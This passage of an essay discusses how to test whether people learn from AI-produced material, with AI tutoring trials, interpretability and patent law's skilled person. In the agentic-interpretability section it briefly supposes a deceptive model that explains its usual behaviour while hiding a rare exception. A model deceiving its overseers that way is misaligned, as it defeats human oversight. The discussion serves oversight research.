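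PatchLens users found their tool less mentally demanding, and fewer of them complained about jargon or missing background knowledge. They rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 against 3.30, although they answered fewer questions correctly. Asking novices which tool was easier to learn from might therefore have led a scorer to pick the one that taught them less.

No experts took part, so the study can't show which tool experts would have learned more from. Lincroft and colleagues do give a good example of how experts and beginners can interpret the same result differently. When a patch leaves the model's output unchanged, a researcher learns that the relevant information is probably somewhere else and uses that to plan the next experiment, while a beginner can't tell whether the prompt was badly chosen or the tool is broken.

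PatchLens also simplifies the technique in a way that might frustrate researchers. It changes one position in one pair of prompts at a time, whereas a research experiment would test many. The designers turned down a request for patching in several places because it would have made the idea less clear to beginners.

### One proof in two versions

Suppose a system finds a proof that every odd square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. It writes a short version:

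$$(2k+1)^2 = 4k(k+1)+1,\ \text{and } k(k+1) \text{ is even.}$$

The full version starts from the fact that any odd number can be written as $2k+1$. Multiplying out the square gives $4k^2+4k+1$, which is then rewritten as $4k(k+1)+1$. Because $k$ and $k+1$ are neighbours, one of them must be even. Their product is therefore even, and four times an even number is a multiple of 8. The version ends with examples, such as $7^2 = 49 = 48+1$.

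A novice may not see why $k(k+1)$ is even, or why that matters. Someone fluent in algebra who has never met this argument needs only the point about neighbouring numbers, and in the full version that point sits among several steps the reader could do without help. Both then try new problems that use the same idea, such as showing that $n^3-n$ is always divisible by 6. Here are some invented learning gains, in percentage points:

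| Observer | Short version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | +5 | +30 |
| Person fluent in algebra | +20 | +10 |

If an artifact needs a gain of 15 points to pass, only the full version passes with the novice and only the short one passes with the fluent reader. Neither reader is the cautious choice, because each would approve a version that teaches the other too little. A system that had to satisfy novices would learn to explain everything, and fluent readers would learn half as much as they could have, while a system that had to satisfy fluent readers would leave out explanations that novices need.

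Averaging the two groups' scores doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on the proportion of each group in the audience. Using the effect sizes from the 2025 meta-analysis, and assuming that scores are equally spread in both groups, the version with less support would have the higher average once knowledgeable learners made up more than about 54% of the audience.

Both people can learn the idea here, and only the presentation differs. A scorer who wants to know whether people can learn the idea could let each person choose a version, or offer the short proof with explanations that open on request. If everyone will receive the same fixed text, the scorer needs to test it on both novices and experts.

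## People with AI help: tested with the tool or after it is removed

Someone with an AI assistant can ask it questions about a text instead of relying on the text alone. This makes a person with AI help an attractive reference observer, and a realistic one now that so many people use these tools. But "a person with AI help" can mean two very different observers, one who takes the test with the tool and one who studies with the tool but takes the test without it.

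### What each score measures

Let $s(P)$ be a person's test score alone and $s(P{+}T)$ the same person's score with a tool. The unaided gain from an artifact is

$$U = s_{\text{after}}(P)-s_{\text{before}}(P),$$

whether or not the person used AI while studying. The assisted score is $s_{\text{after}}(P{+}T)$, and a like-for-like assisted gain would allow the tool on both occasions:

$$A = s_{\text{after}}(P{+}T)-s_{\text{before}}(P{+}T).$$

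In practice, researchers often compare people who have the tool with people who don't. That credits the person with everything the tool contributes.

A simple model shows how large this contribution can be. Suppose a person copies the tool's answer on a share $c$ of the questions and relies on their own knowledge for the rest. If the tool is right with probability $q$ and the person with probability $p$, then

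$$s(P{+}T)=cq+(1-c)p.$$

Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and a person copies its answers on 90% of the questions. The person learns only a little from studying the artifact.

| | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 30% | 35% |
| With the tool | 88.5% | 89% |

A score of 89% would satisfy almost any pass rule, although the person has learned very little. Their score with the tool is only half a point higher than it was with the tool before learning, because nine answers in ten don't depend on what the person knows. The final score on an assisted test can therefore overstate what a person knows, and the gain in assisted scores can miss almost all of what they learned.

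Under the model's assumptions, people copy the tool as readily when it is wrong as when it is right. Someone who knows more might catch some of the tool's mistakes and not copy them. An unaided test may not measure this valuable skill. But to credit the person with it, a scorer also needs to know how well the tool does on its own.

### A chatbot that raised practice scores and lowered exam scores

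*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of score from a field experiment at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems.

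The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. The control group had its textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat interface to the language model GPT-4 with a brief instruction to tutor students and follow their requests. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but came with correct solutions, a list of common mistakes and an instruction never to give the full answer.

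One problem asked for the line through $(-2,3)$ parallel to $2x-3y+5=0$. If a student asked for the answer, GPT Base would typically give an equation, while GPT Tutor would ask what the student had tried. GPT Tutor's instructions also included a warning for students who took the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. A student who copies $2x-3y+13=0$ can get the practice problem right without learning how to solve it when the exam gives a different line.

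The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the control group's averages and the estimated effect of each tool. Adding them together gives these scores:

| Help during practice | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Suppose a scorer requires a group to beat the control group by ten points. Both AI groups pass on the practice problems, where GPT Base users beat the control group by 14 points and GPT Tutor users by 36. Neither passes on the exam. GPT Base users score about five points lower than students who never had AI, with a 95% confidence interval of about one to ten points lower. For GPT Tutor users, the interval runs from about three points worse to two points better, so the group with the highest practice scores learned little or nothing extra.

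Students with GPT Base mostly seem to have copied its answers. The researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered students' practice scores. Arithmetic errors lowered them about as much as logical errors did, though high school students should find arithmetic errors easier to spot. Logical errors had no detectable effect on scores on the matching exam questions, though students who had studied the faulty reasoning and believed it should have repeated it there.

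GPT Base alone also scored higher (51%) than its users did on average (42%). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because graders marked the students' work against a detailed rubric. Still, there is no sign that students using the chatbot did better than the chatbot alone.

Both tools narrowed the spread of practice scores, but the spread on the exam didn't change significantly. Testing students with the tool would therefore make weak and strong students look more alike than they are, and the choice between them as observers would seem less important than it is. The students also misjudged how much they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had done worse, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better.

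The experiment has limits. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in withholding answers and in having the right ones, so we can't tell which change prevented the harm. The exam came straight after practice. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, points out that the study covered one subject at one school when chatbots were still new. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would raise the assisted scores of students who copy, but it's hard to see why it would help them in the exam.

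Professionals can show the same pattern. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) describe a study by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software engineers learned a programming library that was new to them. Those who used an AI assistant did much worse on a later test without AI. These engineers are closer than schoolchildren to the people who might one day have to check an AI system's code.

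Sometimes the benefit of AI help does not carry over to exams. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) describes a chat tutor for students learning to write mathematical proofs. One group got access before the other, and its homework scores rose by 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.1). The advantage disappeared once the other group also had access, and it never appeared in exam scores.

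### Trials in which AI help led to learning

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a trial that Kestin and colleagues published in 2025. Each student had one physics lesson in class and one from an AI tutor in their dorm, with brief tests before and after each. The students with the AI tutor learned considerably more on both topics, surface tension and fluid flow. The comparison was demanding because the classroom lessons used active learning, in which students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. As with GPT Tutor, the designers gave the AI correct solutions.

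Contractor and Reyes tested ordinary ChatGPT without any such preparation. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and the rest only traditional resources such as web pages. Everyone then took a short test alone. Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) above the others' average of 56.3% (p = 0.034). A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

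The essays show that an assisted test can also miss learning. Essays written with AI available were only slightly better than those written without it, and the difference could have been chance. A week later everyone wrote a second essay without AI, and the students who had used it earlier now wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. A scorer who marked only the first essays would have concluded that AI made almost no difference.

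The largest of these trials studied preparation for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 2,383 students. Each took a 27-question test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated educational videos, and then took a second test alone. The AI tutors were 13 general-purpose language models with simple instructions. They were told which questions the student had got wrong in the first test but were not shown the second.

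Students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), or roughly one and a half to two extra correct answers. They gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, which was within the limits the researchers had set for equivalence. The mathematics section also met those limits on its own, but the verbal section did not.

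The gain over the videos is good evidence of learning that lasted at least until the end of the session. The evidence for equivalence with human tutors is weaker than one would expect from the number of students, because the test had only 1.59 degrees of freedom after adjustment for students who shared a tutor. This is probably because a few human tutors taught most of the sessions. The researchers also work for Handshake AI, whose platform supplied the students.

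Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in ordinary classrooms at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Google's Gemini for two of their four mathematics lessons each week. Its Guided Learning mode is meant to lead students towards an answer rather than provide one. After eight weeks of lessons, those classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the other classes (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488) on tests that an outside consultancy designed and ran.

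### Why the results differ

| Help | Comparison group | Difference on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot for mathematics practice (Bastani and colleagues) | Same problems, with books and notes | −5.4 points |
| Chatbot that gives only hints (Bastani and colleagues) | Same problems, with books and notes | −0.4 points |
| Ordinary ChatGPT for a new topic (Contractor and Reyes) | Reading and web pages | +6.7 points, then +5.1 a week later |
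| AI tutors for the GRE (Northcutt and colleagues) | Unrelated videos | +6.2 points |
| Gemini in teacher-led lessons (Google & Fab AI) | Usual lessons | +0.26 standard deviations |

Part of the variation comes from the comparison groups. The Turkish control group practiced exactly the kind of problem that was on the exam, which is a strong baseline. The GRE control group's only useful preparation was five minutes reviewing its mistakes. An AI tutor could easily look good compared with videos but useless compared with an hour of practice.

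The best explanation for the remaining differences in results is whether the tool did the work that the student needed to do. Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 other estimates from 13 randomized experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often occurred where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains often occurred where it acted as a coach.

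This could also explain why ordinary ChatGPT helped in their own experiment. In Turkey the tool did the mathematics for students, but here it did some of the drafting, which left more time for the facts the test covered. Students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching.

How people used the tool mattered too. Contractor and Reyes classed 49% of AI users as working with the tool, mainly by asking it to explain things, and 32% as leaving the work to it. The first group kept its test gains a week later. The second group wrote better essays with AI but lost all of that advantage once it was removed. But the students chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

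Bastani and colleagues gave students a reason to copy, since practice scores counted towards their grades. In the Sierra Leone lessons, only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get an answer, and Gemini gave direct solutions in 2.1% of its messages. But teachers also set the goals, wrote the opening prompts, had students work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. The trial tested all of this together, so Gemini alone might have achieved much less.

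Adapting exercises to each student may also help. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI tutors, describes a five-month trial by Chung and colleagues in which every student had an AI tutor. Students did better on an unaided final exam when the system adapted the order and difficulty of the problems to their work than when it used a fixed sequence.

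Learning outcomes do not seem to depend mainly on how powerful the model is. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between platforms or between versions of ChatGPT. It also found no significant difference between types of learning task, so the explanation based on who does the work remains tentative.

A scorer who uses "a person with AI help" as the reference observer also needs to specify what that person already knows, because the benefit of the help can depend on it. In Sierra Leone, the benefit grew by 0.195 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of initial mathematical skill. If that relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and a student one below gained about 0.06. Contractor and Reyes also found that gains tended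 to be larger among students with better grades.

### A model that teaches its user about itself

The trials above concern subjects that people already understand. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue for AI help where no human teacher exists. They want language models to help people understand the models themselves. Researchers usually study a model by inspecting its internals, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. In agentic interpretability, the model talks with the user, infers what the user knows and chooses explanations to suit.

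The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study had to work out each idea from a few examples and could not ask why a bishop had gone to g5. The strongest positive case for an observer with AI help is that a model that could answer such questions might make far more of its ideas learnable, including to people who are not champions. Kim and colleagues hope that people could learn superhuman concepts this way instead of falling further behind.

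They also consider the idea less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that may be deceptive, because a conversation may leave out things that a thorough inspection would find. They add that evaluation is difficult because the user's replies shape the explanation, and another user would have a different conversation.

An unaided test fits this proposal well. After the conversation, a scorer could take the model away, ask the user to predict what it will do in new situations, and then run it to check the predictions. An assisted test would be useless here because the user could ask the model what it would do.

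The tutoring trials offer only limited encouragement, because GPT Tutor and the Harvard tutor had correct solutions to work from, and nobody has an answer key for the inner workings of a large model. Good predictions would show that the user had learned the model's usual behaviour, but not that the model's account of its reasons was true. A deceptive model could accurately teach users how it usually behaves and leave out a rare but important exception.

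A good explanation also doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from it. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of AI tutoring and found that 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, while only 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task.

### One engineer with tools

*FactoryBench* (2026) used a reference human with tools. It tests how well language models interpret an industrial robot's sensor readings. A model might have to work out when the robot began lifting an object, what will follow a collision, or what the force on a joint would have been if the load had been set wrongly. To find out what score was achievable, the researchers had a robotics expert answer 60 questions and allowed any tools except language models.

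| Type of question | Expert | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot is doing | 96% | 71% |
| What an event will cause | 98% | 66% |
| What would have happened otherwise | 63% | above the expert |

Letting the expert use tools makes sense because few people could judge a joint's movement from raw columns of numbers. Without software, the test would mostly have measured how well and how patiently the expert could read those numbers. Excluding language models also makes sense, because otherwise the human score would partly measure the systems that the benchmark was meant to compare with people.

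But the reference is one expert, so the high scores are weak evidence of what a typical engineer could do. They do show that the answers were in the data and that someone could find them, which is what the researchers mainly wanted to know. No question in this sample would have met ARC-AGI-3's requirement of two independent solvers, however well the expert did.

The weak result on the last type of question is even harder to interpret. The researchers attribute it to a lack of good tools for such predictions. If they are right, the same engineer would be a stronger reference human with better software. But with only one expert, nobody can tell whether the weak result was due to the tools or the engineer.

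### Whether a tool that is always available is part of the person

*FactoryBench* treats ordinary software as part of the engineer's equipment, and some people would say the same of AI. Nobody tests accountants without spreadsheets or short-sighted drivers without glasses, because those results would say nothing about how they do their jobs. If people will always have an AI tool when they deal with an artifact, the argument goes, then the person with the tool is the real observer. (Patent law has a similar dispute over the tools of its imagined skilled worker.)

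The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defend a stronger version in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believed the museum was at that address before he looked.

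An AI tool is only partly comparable to Otto's notebook. Otto always has the notebook, consults it easily and trusts what it contains, and much the same could be true of a chatbot and its user. But Otto also wrote the entries himself, having once accepted them as true, whereas a chatbot's user has never considered its answer to a new question. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this earlier acceptance is necessary. Otto's automatic trust also makes the notebook work like memory, but an overseer should not trust an AI tool automatically.

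The argument is still good for some purposes. If an AI system designs a repair procedure and a technician will always carry it out with an AI assistant, the assisted score is the right measure of whether the repair will succeed. But that score does not show that the technician understands the procedure, and an overseer may need to understand it.

A tool can fail, cost too much or be unavailable when someone needs it. Cost is becoming less of a problem, as the cheapest AI tutor in the GRE study cost about seven cents per session. But people who have a tool may not use it. In two trials described in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), schools set aside time for pupils to use an AI reading platform. Nearly half of those without a human tutor to encourage them never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. A score from people who were told to use the tool would badly overstate what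 those pupils could do.

People who rely on a tool may lose the ability to work without it, or never gain it. Liu, Christian and colleagues conclude that they also become less persistent (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to avoid the thinking that learning requires.

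A defender of assisted tests can argue that calculators made people worse at arithmetic and that this hardly mattered. That argument is reasonable for a tool that is always available and nearly always right. Bastani and colleagues answered that chatbots are much less reliable than calculators and affect a much wider range of skills. The reliability objection is much weaker for school mathematics than it was in 2023, but it remains strong for artifacts at the limit of what AI can do, where people have the least experience of when the tool goes wrong.

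The most serious objection is that a tool resembling the system being judged may miss the same mistakes that system makes. Suppose ten of a system's 100 explanations contain a serious mistake. An assistant with different weaknesses misses two of the ten, while one built on the same model as the system misses eight. A user who follows the assistant will accept two bad explanations with the first assistant and eight with the second. A user who can independently catch half of what the assistant misses will accept one with the first and four with the second.

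*FactoryBench* gives a small example of this problem, with a language model in place of the person. The model had several tools, including a forecasting program. It did 10.5 points worse on hypothetical questions when it delegated the forecasts, and the loss was concentrated where it adopted the program's figure unchanged. Three of the models being tested also graded the free-form answers. A separate grader agreed with their verdicts on 95% of a sample of 100 answers, though this doesn't rule out a mistake that all the graders share.

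In the extreme case, the tool is a copy of the system itself. A person with a copy of AlphaZero could predict nearly all its moves without understanding any of them. Under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, that person would be like the oracle who already knows the best strategy, so AlphaZero's play would count as neither novel nor learnable for anyone who can run the copy.

A scorer who wants to count the tool as part of the person could therefore plant mistakes in the tool's answers and record how many the person accepts. A person who catches most of them contributes something to the assisted score, even if they couldn't have produced the answers alone. In the Turkish experiment, GPT Base made many mistakes of its own, and students copied them.

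## A legal standard that may rise with AI: the ordinary skilled person in patent law

Patent law had a reference human long before AI. A US patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for about 20 years, and in return the owner publishes a description of how to make it. Both the right and the description depend on an imagined practitioner, the "person having ordinary skill in the art", where "art" means the technical field. Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, traces this figure to an 1850 case in which the Supreme Court compared an inventor's work with that of an "ordinary mechanic". Lawyers now disagree about whether to assume that this person has an AI system.

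### One imagined practitioner, two tests

Under section 103 of the US patent statute, an applicant can't patent an invention that would have been obvious to the skilled person before the filing date, given the prior art (whatever was already patented, published, on sale or otherwise available to the public).

The patent must also teach the same person. Section 112 requires a description clear and full enough to enable anyone skilled in the field to make and use the invention, a requirement lawyers call enablement. Readers may have to run some experiments, but the patent fails if they would need "undue experimentation".

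Obviousness is roughly a test of novelty, and enablement is a test of learnability. Together they resemble a test given before and after study, because the skilled person must be unable to arrive at the invention before reading the patent and able to make it afterward.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO)'s *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes how courts set the level of ordinary skill. The Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals, considers the problems typical of the field, earlier solutions to them, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology and the education of people working in the field. One factor may outweigh the rest. For a drug patent, a court might define the skilled person as a chemist with a doctorate and a few years of laboratory experience.

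The law presumes that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art, which no real person does, but has only ordinary ability to build on it. Court decisions cited in the Intellectual Property Owners Association's *IPO Comments on Impact of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024) rule out geniuses and people who set out to innovate, though the Supreme Court added in 2007 that the skilled person has "ordinary creativity" and is not an automaton.

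### What changes when the person has a model

Suppose we could measure skill on a single scale. Let $s$ be the skilled person's level, $d$ the level needed to arrive at an invention from the prior art alone, and $r$ the level needed to make it from the patent's text. The patent passes both tests if

$$r \le s < d.$$

If AI tools raise the person's level by $a$, the condition becomes $r \le s+a < d$. In the invented cases below, the person is at level 5 without AI and level 8 with it.

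| Invention | Level needed to arrive at it | Level needed to make it from the text | Person without AI | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | Obvious | Obvious |
| B | 7 | 3 | Passes | Obvious |
| C | 10 | 4 | Passes | Passes |
| D | 10 | 7 | Text insufficient | Passes |

Giving the skilled person AI leaves the number of passing patents at two, but D replaces B. B now fails because the person could have thought of it with AI. D now passes because the AI supplies steps that the patent's text leaves out. Raising the standard therefore makes the obviousness test harder to pass and the enablement test easier.

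Suppose, for example, that earlier papers describe a compound that blocks an enzyme but damages the liver. An applicant for a drug patent finds a safer relative and claims it along with 500 similar compounds, but describes how to make only three of them. A chemist without an AI model might have to work out hundreds of syntheses and test the products, which could easily count as undue experimentation. With a model that proposes syntheses and predicts which compounds will work, the same chemist might need only a few weeks, and the three examples could be enough.

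But the chemist could also have asked that model for a safer version of the known compound before the patent existed. If the model would have put the applicant's compound near the top of a short list, and the chemist would have had good reason to expect it to work, the compound starts to look obvious.

Both results depend on the model being reliable. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) contrasts coding, where AI already reduces the experimentation a reader needs, with drug discovery, where it may produce many useless candidates that people have to sort through in the laboratory. A model that returns 10,000 candidates, ten of which work, does little to make the invention obvious or the text sufficient. Models have since improved, yet *AI and inventive step* (2026), an August note from the European law firm Carpmaels & Ransford, still describes AI predictions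 in the life sciences as potentially useful but probably not decisive on their own.

The tool may also affect the test for obviousness more than the test for adequate disclosure, or the reverse. A model that suggests good molecules but gives little help with making them would make more drugs obvious without making any thin disclosure adequate. A model that explains technical documents well but rarely produces a good idea would benefit applicants, because it would make more thin disclosures adequate without making more inventions obvious.

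If disclosures become shorter, a patent might teach only readers who have an AI tool. Perritt accepts that AI "enlarges enablement", since a model can explain an obscurely described invention, but he insists that applicants must disclose enough concrete detail to show that they possess the invention. This requirement would stop people from patenting vague ideas, but a patent could meet it and still be very hard to follow without AI.

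AUTM (2024), which represents university technology transfer professionals, wants any patent that relies on an AI tool for enablement to describe the tool well enough for readers to carry out the invention. In unpredictable fields, it also wants applicants to validate the tool against the accepted method that doesn't use AI. IEEE-USA (2024), an engineers' organization, thinks that prediction and simulation tools changed the meaning of "undue experimentation" long ago, and that the larger social question is who has access to them. A disclosure that works only with a particular model from 2026 may also teach much less once the provider withdraws that model.

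### The 2024 request for comments and the replies

The USPTO published its request on 30 April 2024, with 15 questions and a deadline of 29 July. It stressed that asking them did not mean it had taken a position. In Question 6, it asked whether the "person" must be human, and how the availability of AI affects that person's skill. In Question 7, it asked how to decide which AI tools are in common use, and whether to presume that the skilled person knows and uses them. It also asked about enablement and about models trained on information from after the filing date.

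Commenters had disagreed in earlier consultations. In response to a 2019 request for comments, some argued that machines are not persons and so could not affect the standard, while others expected widely available AI to raise it. In 2023, some wanted the Office to treat an AI system's contribution to an invention as obvious by default.

Four replies to the 2024 request show the range of views.

| Reply | Must the person be human? | Effect of AI on ordinary skill |
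|---|---|---|
| CCIA | No | Raises it in fields that use AI |
| IEEE-USA | No, the person is already hypothetical | Counts like earlier search and simulation tools |
| Intellectual Property Owners Association | Obviousness concerns a human mind | May raise it, case by case |
| AUTM | Yes | May change it one day, but the bar should be high |

AI may raise the standard even if the law requires the skilled person to be human. CCIA points out that a computer is not a skilled person, but an engineer with a computer has more skill than one without. The same reasoning applies to AI.

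AUTM is cautious about raising the standard partly because people can absorb only so much information. A tool may find 5,000 relevant papers, but an ordinary chemist won't understand them all. AUTM's members, who filed over 160,000 patents in the decade to 2022, also have a lot to lose from a higher standard.

*Patent Obviousness in the AI Era*, an overview of the replies by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the High Tech Inventors Alliance and the Council for Innovation Promotion think AI raises the standard. The Innovation Alliance disagreed, arguing that the skilled person already has access to all the relevant prior art. This is a good argument against treating the person as more capable because of AI search, but it doesn't cover tools that design circuits or predict how a molecule will behave.

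The replies were less precise about common use. The Intellectual Property Owners Association would count a tool if people in the field could obtain it and frequently used it when the applicant filed, provided that the model and its training data predate the filing. CCIA would rely on existing programmes in which examiners visit companies and receive technical training. Neither suggests how many practitioners must use a tool before it becomes ordinary. If 40% of chemists use a model, a majority rule would exclude it from the skilled person's tools, but a rule based on "frequent" use might not.

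AI could also raise the standard by adding to what the skilled person supposedly knows, even if that person has no AI tools. The website All Prior Art publishes huge numbers of automatically generated ideas, and nobody has read most of them. If they count as prior art, the law will presume that the skilled person knows them. The Intellectual Property Owners Association argues that such collections are not publicly accessible, because a diligent searcher would not expect to find anything relevant there. IEEE-USA would let them count if people can search them, but would presume that bulk disclosures do not enable anyone to make what they describe. The second approach seems better to me, because it depends on whether a reader could use the idea, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it.

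### Arguments for raising the standard

IPWatchdog's *AI and the Level of Ordinary Skill* (January 2025) argues that patent offices should account for AI when they judge what an ordinary skilled person can do. In 2015, a researcher might have screened a few thousand compounds over several months. Ten years later, the same researcher could screen millions in days and get suggestions for new molecules. If an office ignores this change, it will grant patents for what has become routine work. The article argues that no new law is necessary, because the usual factors for setting the level of skill already cover tools and the speed of innovation.

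The best reply is that having a tool doesn't mean using it to reach a particular answer. A chemist who could have screened a million compounds might not have looked for the relevant property, chosen the right model or picked the winning candidate from the results. European law makes this distinction by asking what the skilled person would have done, not just what they could have done. But the reply weakens as the tools improve, because a chemist who can simply ask for the best candidate has fewer choices to make.

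A reader commented below the article that expensive AI tools could leave independent inventors unable to patent anything they invent unaided. The article's answer is that the standard should reflect the tools ordinary practitioners can reasonably obtain, not the proprietary systems of elite institutions. That protects small inventors from comparison with the most expensive tools, but not with tools that most of their competitors can afford and they can't.

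In *The Non-Obvious Razor & Generative AI*, Haque, Rose and DeSetto (2024) add the public-interest argument that people may become afraid to use chatbots for ordinary problems if companies can patent results that anyone could get from one. Since examination usually happens two or three years after filing, they suggest that the USPTO archive models so that an examiner can give simple prompts to one from the filing date. Under their proposal, an invention that the examiner can't easily reproduce this way would count as non-obvious "by definition".

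This proposal would partly replace the imagined person with an experiment, but the experiment would be hard to run fairly. Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, an article by European patent attorneys, point out that a model's answers vary with its settings and from one run to the next. Suppose an archived model produces the claimed invention in 2% of runs. The chance of seeing it at least once is

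$$1-0.98^{5}\approx 10\% \quad\text{in five runs, and}\quad 1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\% \quad\text{in a hundred.}$$

A patient enough opponent could make almost any invention look obvious. The ARC-AGI-3 two-solver rule has the same weakness, since a larger panel makes it easier to satisfy.

Hindsight is an even harder problem. Gierse and colleagues explain that the examiner formulates the technical problem only after seeing the invention, so the old model has to answer a question that perhaps nobody asked at the time. Haque and colleagues recognize that prompts carry this risk and recommend that examiners also try alternative wordings. But their "by definition" is still too strong, because an archived model might miss something that any competent chemist would have tried right away.

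### The fear that everything becomes obvious

In Perritt's worst case for the patent system, AI can invent everything, and a skilled person with the same AI finds everything obvious. He quotes the legal scholar Ryan Abbott, who wrote in 2019 that perhaps "every invention will one day be obvious to commonly used computers". In the model above, $s+a$ would exceed $d$ for every invention. Easier enablement would not save any patents, because an invention must also be nonobvious.

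Perritt hopes sudden insight will preserve the patent system. He distinguishes Thomas Edison's methodical experiments, which AI can imitate, from flashes of insight like Nikola Tesla's idea for an alternating-current motor, which he believes AI cannot have. Inventions that come from such flashes would stay non-obvious even to a computer of ordinary skill.

I don't find this convincing. It depends on a permanent limit to AI that Perritt does not establish, and AI systems now produce ideas that experts did not expect. The distinction also fits poorly with section 103, under which the way an invention was made cannot count against its patentability. Congress adopted that rule in 1952, after a Supreme Court opinion called for a "flash of creative genius". A methodical search can produce a result that no ordinary practitioner would have predicted, and many people can have the same sudden insight.

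A better reply, from IPWatchdog, is that the standard concerns a person with AI, not the AI system alone, and that inventors have the same tools. The best inventors may therefore stay ahead as the ordinary practitioner improves. But this works only while human judgment adds something to the tool's output, because a person who merely copies the AI's answer is the same observer as the AI alone.

Perritt's trials suggest that this point had not arrived by 2025. He asked ChatGPT and Claude why anyone would combine his patent on a radio transceiver with his patent on a drone that exercises dogs. Neither found a good reason. Claude found one for combining the dog drone with another of his patents on managing animals. In a separate assessment, Claude wrongly concluded that an invention was obvious, because it had counted a reference with a later filing date as prior art. These are anecdotes, but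 they show that a model with vast knowledge doesn't automatically find everything obvious.

### Where the standard stands in late 2026

In the United States, the formal standard has not changed. Manatt's *U.S. Patent Office Updates Guidance on Obviousness but Sidesteps Use of AI* notes that the February 2024 guidance on obviousness did not address AI. The USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, issued in November 2025, covers who counts as an inventor and describes AI systems as tools that human inventors use. According to AIPPI's *USPTO issues new inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, that guidance set no standard for inventiveness or for the sufficiency of a disclosure.

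The clearest statement on the skilled person concerns the USPTO's own software. Messinger, in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*, reports that two USPTO officials said the Office's language models apply the conventional standard and do not assume that this person uses a wide-ranging AI tool. The Office requires this in its contracts for developing the models and is monitoring court decisions.

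Examiners may use AI to judge what a person without it would find obvious. This could make patents harder to get even under the old standard, because AI search can find prior art that a human examiner would have missed but that the skilled person is presumed to know.

Courts could still choose a different standard. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) notes that the inventorship guidance binds examiners but not courts, and the same applies to the Office's view of the skilled person. As of January 2025, the Federal Circuit had not ruled on whether the skilled person has AI tools, and it seems not to have done so since. Its decision in *In re Netlist* on 13 November 2026, which IP Update summarizes, upheld findings that two computer-memory patents were obvious, but on ordinary grounds about combining earlier designs.

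Examiners at the European Patent Office (EPO) identify the closest prior art, work out what technical problem the invention solves, and ask whether the skilled person would have arrived at the solution. Gierse and colleagues report that, under the prevailing view as of autumn 2025, this person was not assumed to use generative AI routinely. In two cases, T 1193/23 and T 206/22, EPO appeal boards declined to treat a chatbot's answers as evidence of what the skilled person would have understood. One reason was that the answers did not reflect knowledge at the relevant date. Using an archived model could overcome that objection, but not the boards' concern about unknown training data.

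In January, Clarke-Williams (2026) reported in *European Patent Office judge says AI could force change in obviousness threshold* that an EPO judge thought wider use of AI might require a new threshold for obviousness. As of August, Carpmaels & Ransford considered it unclear whether AI had become a routine tool in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, and thought the core test was unlikely to change soon.

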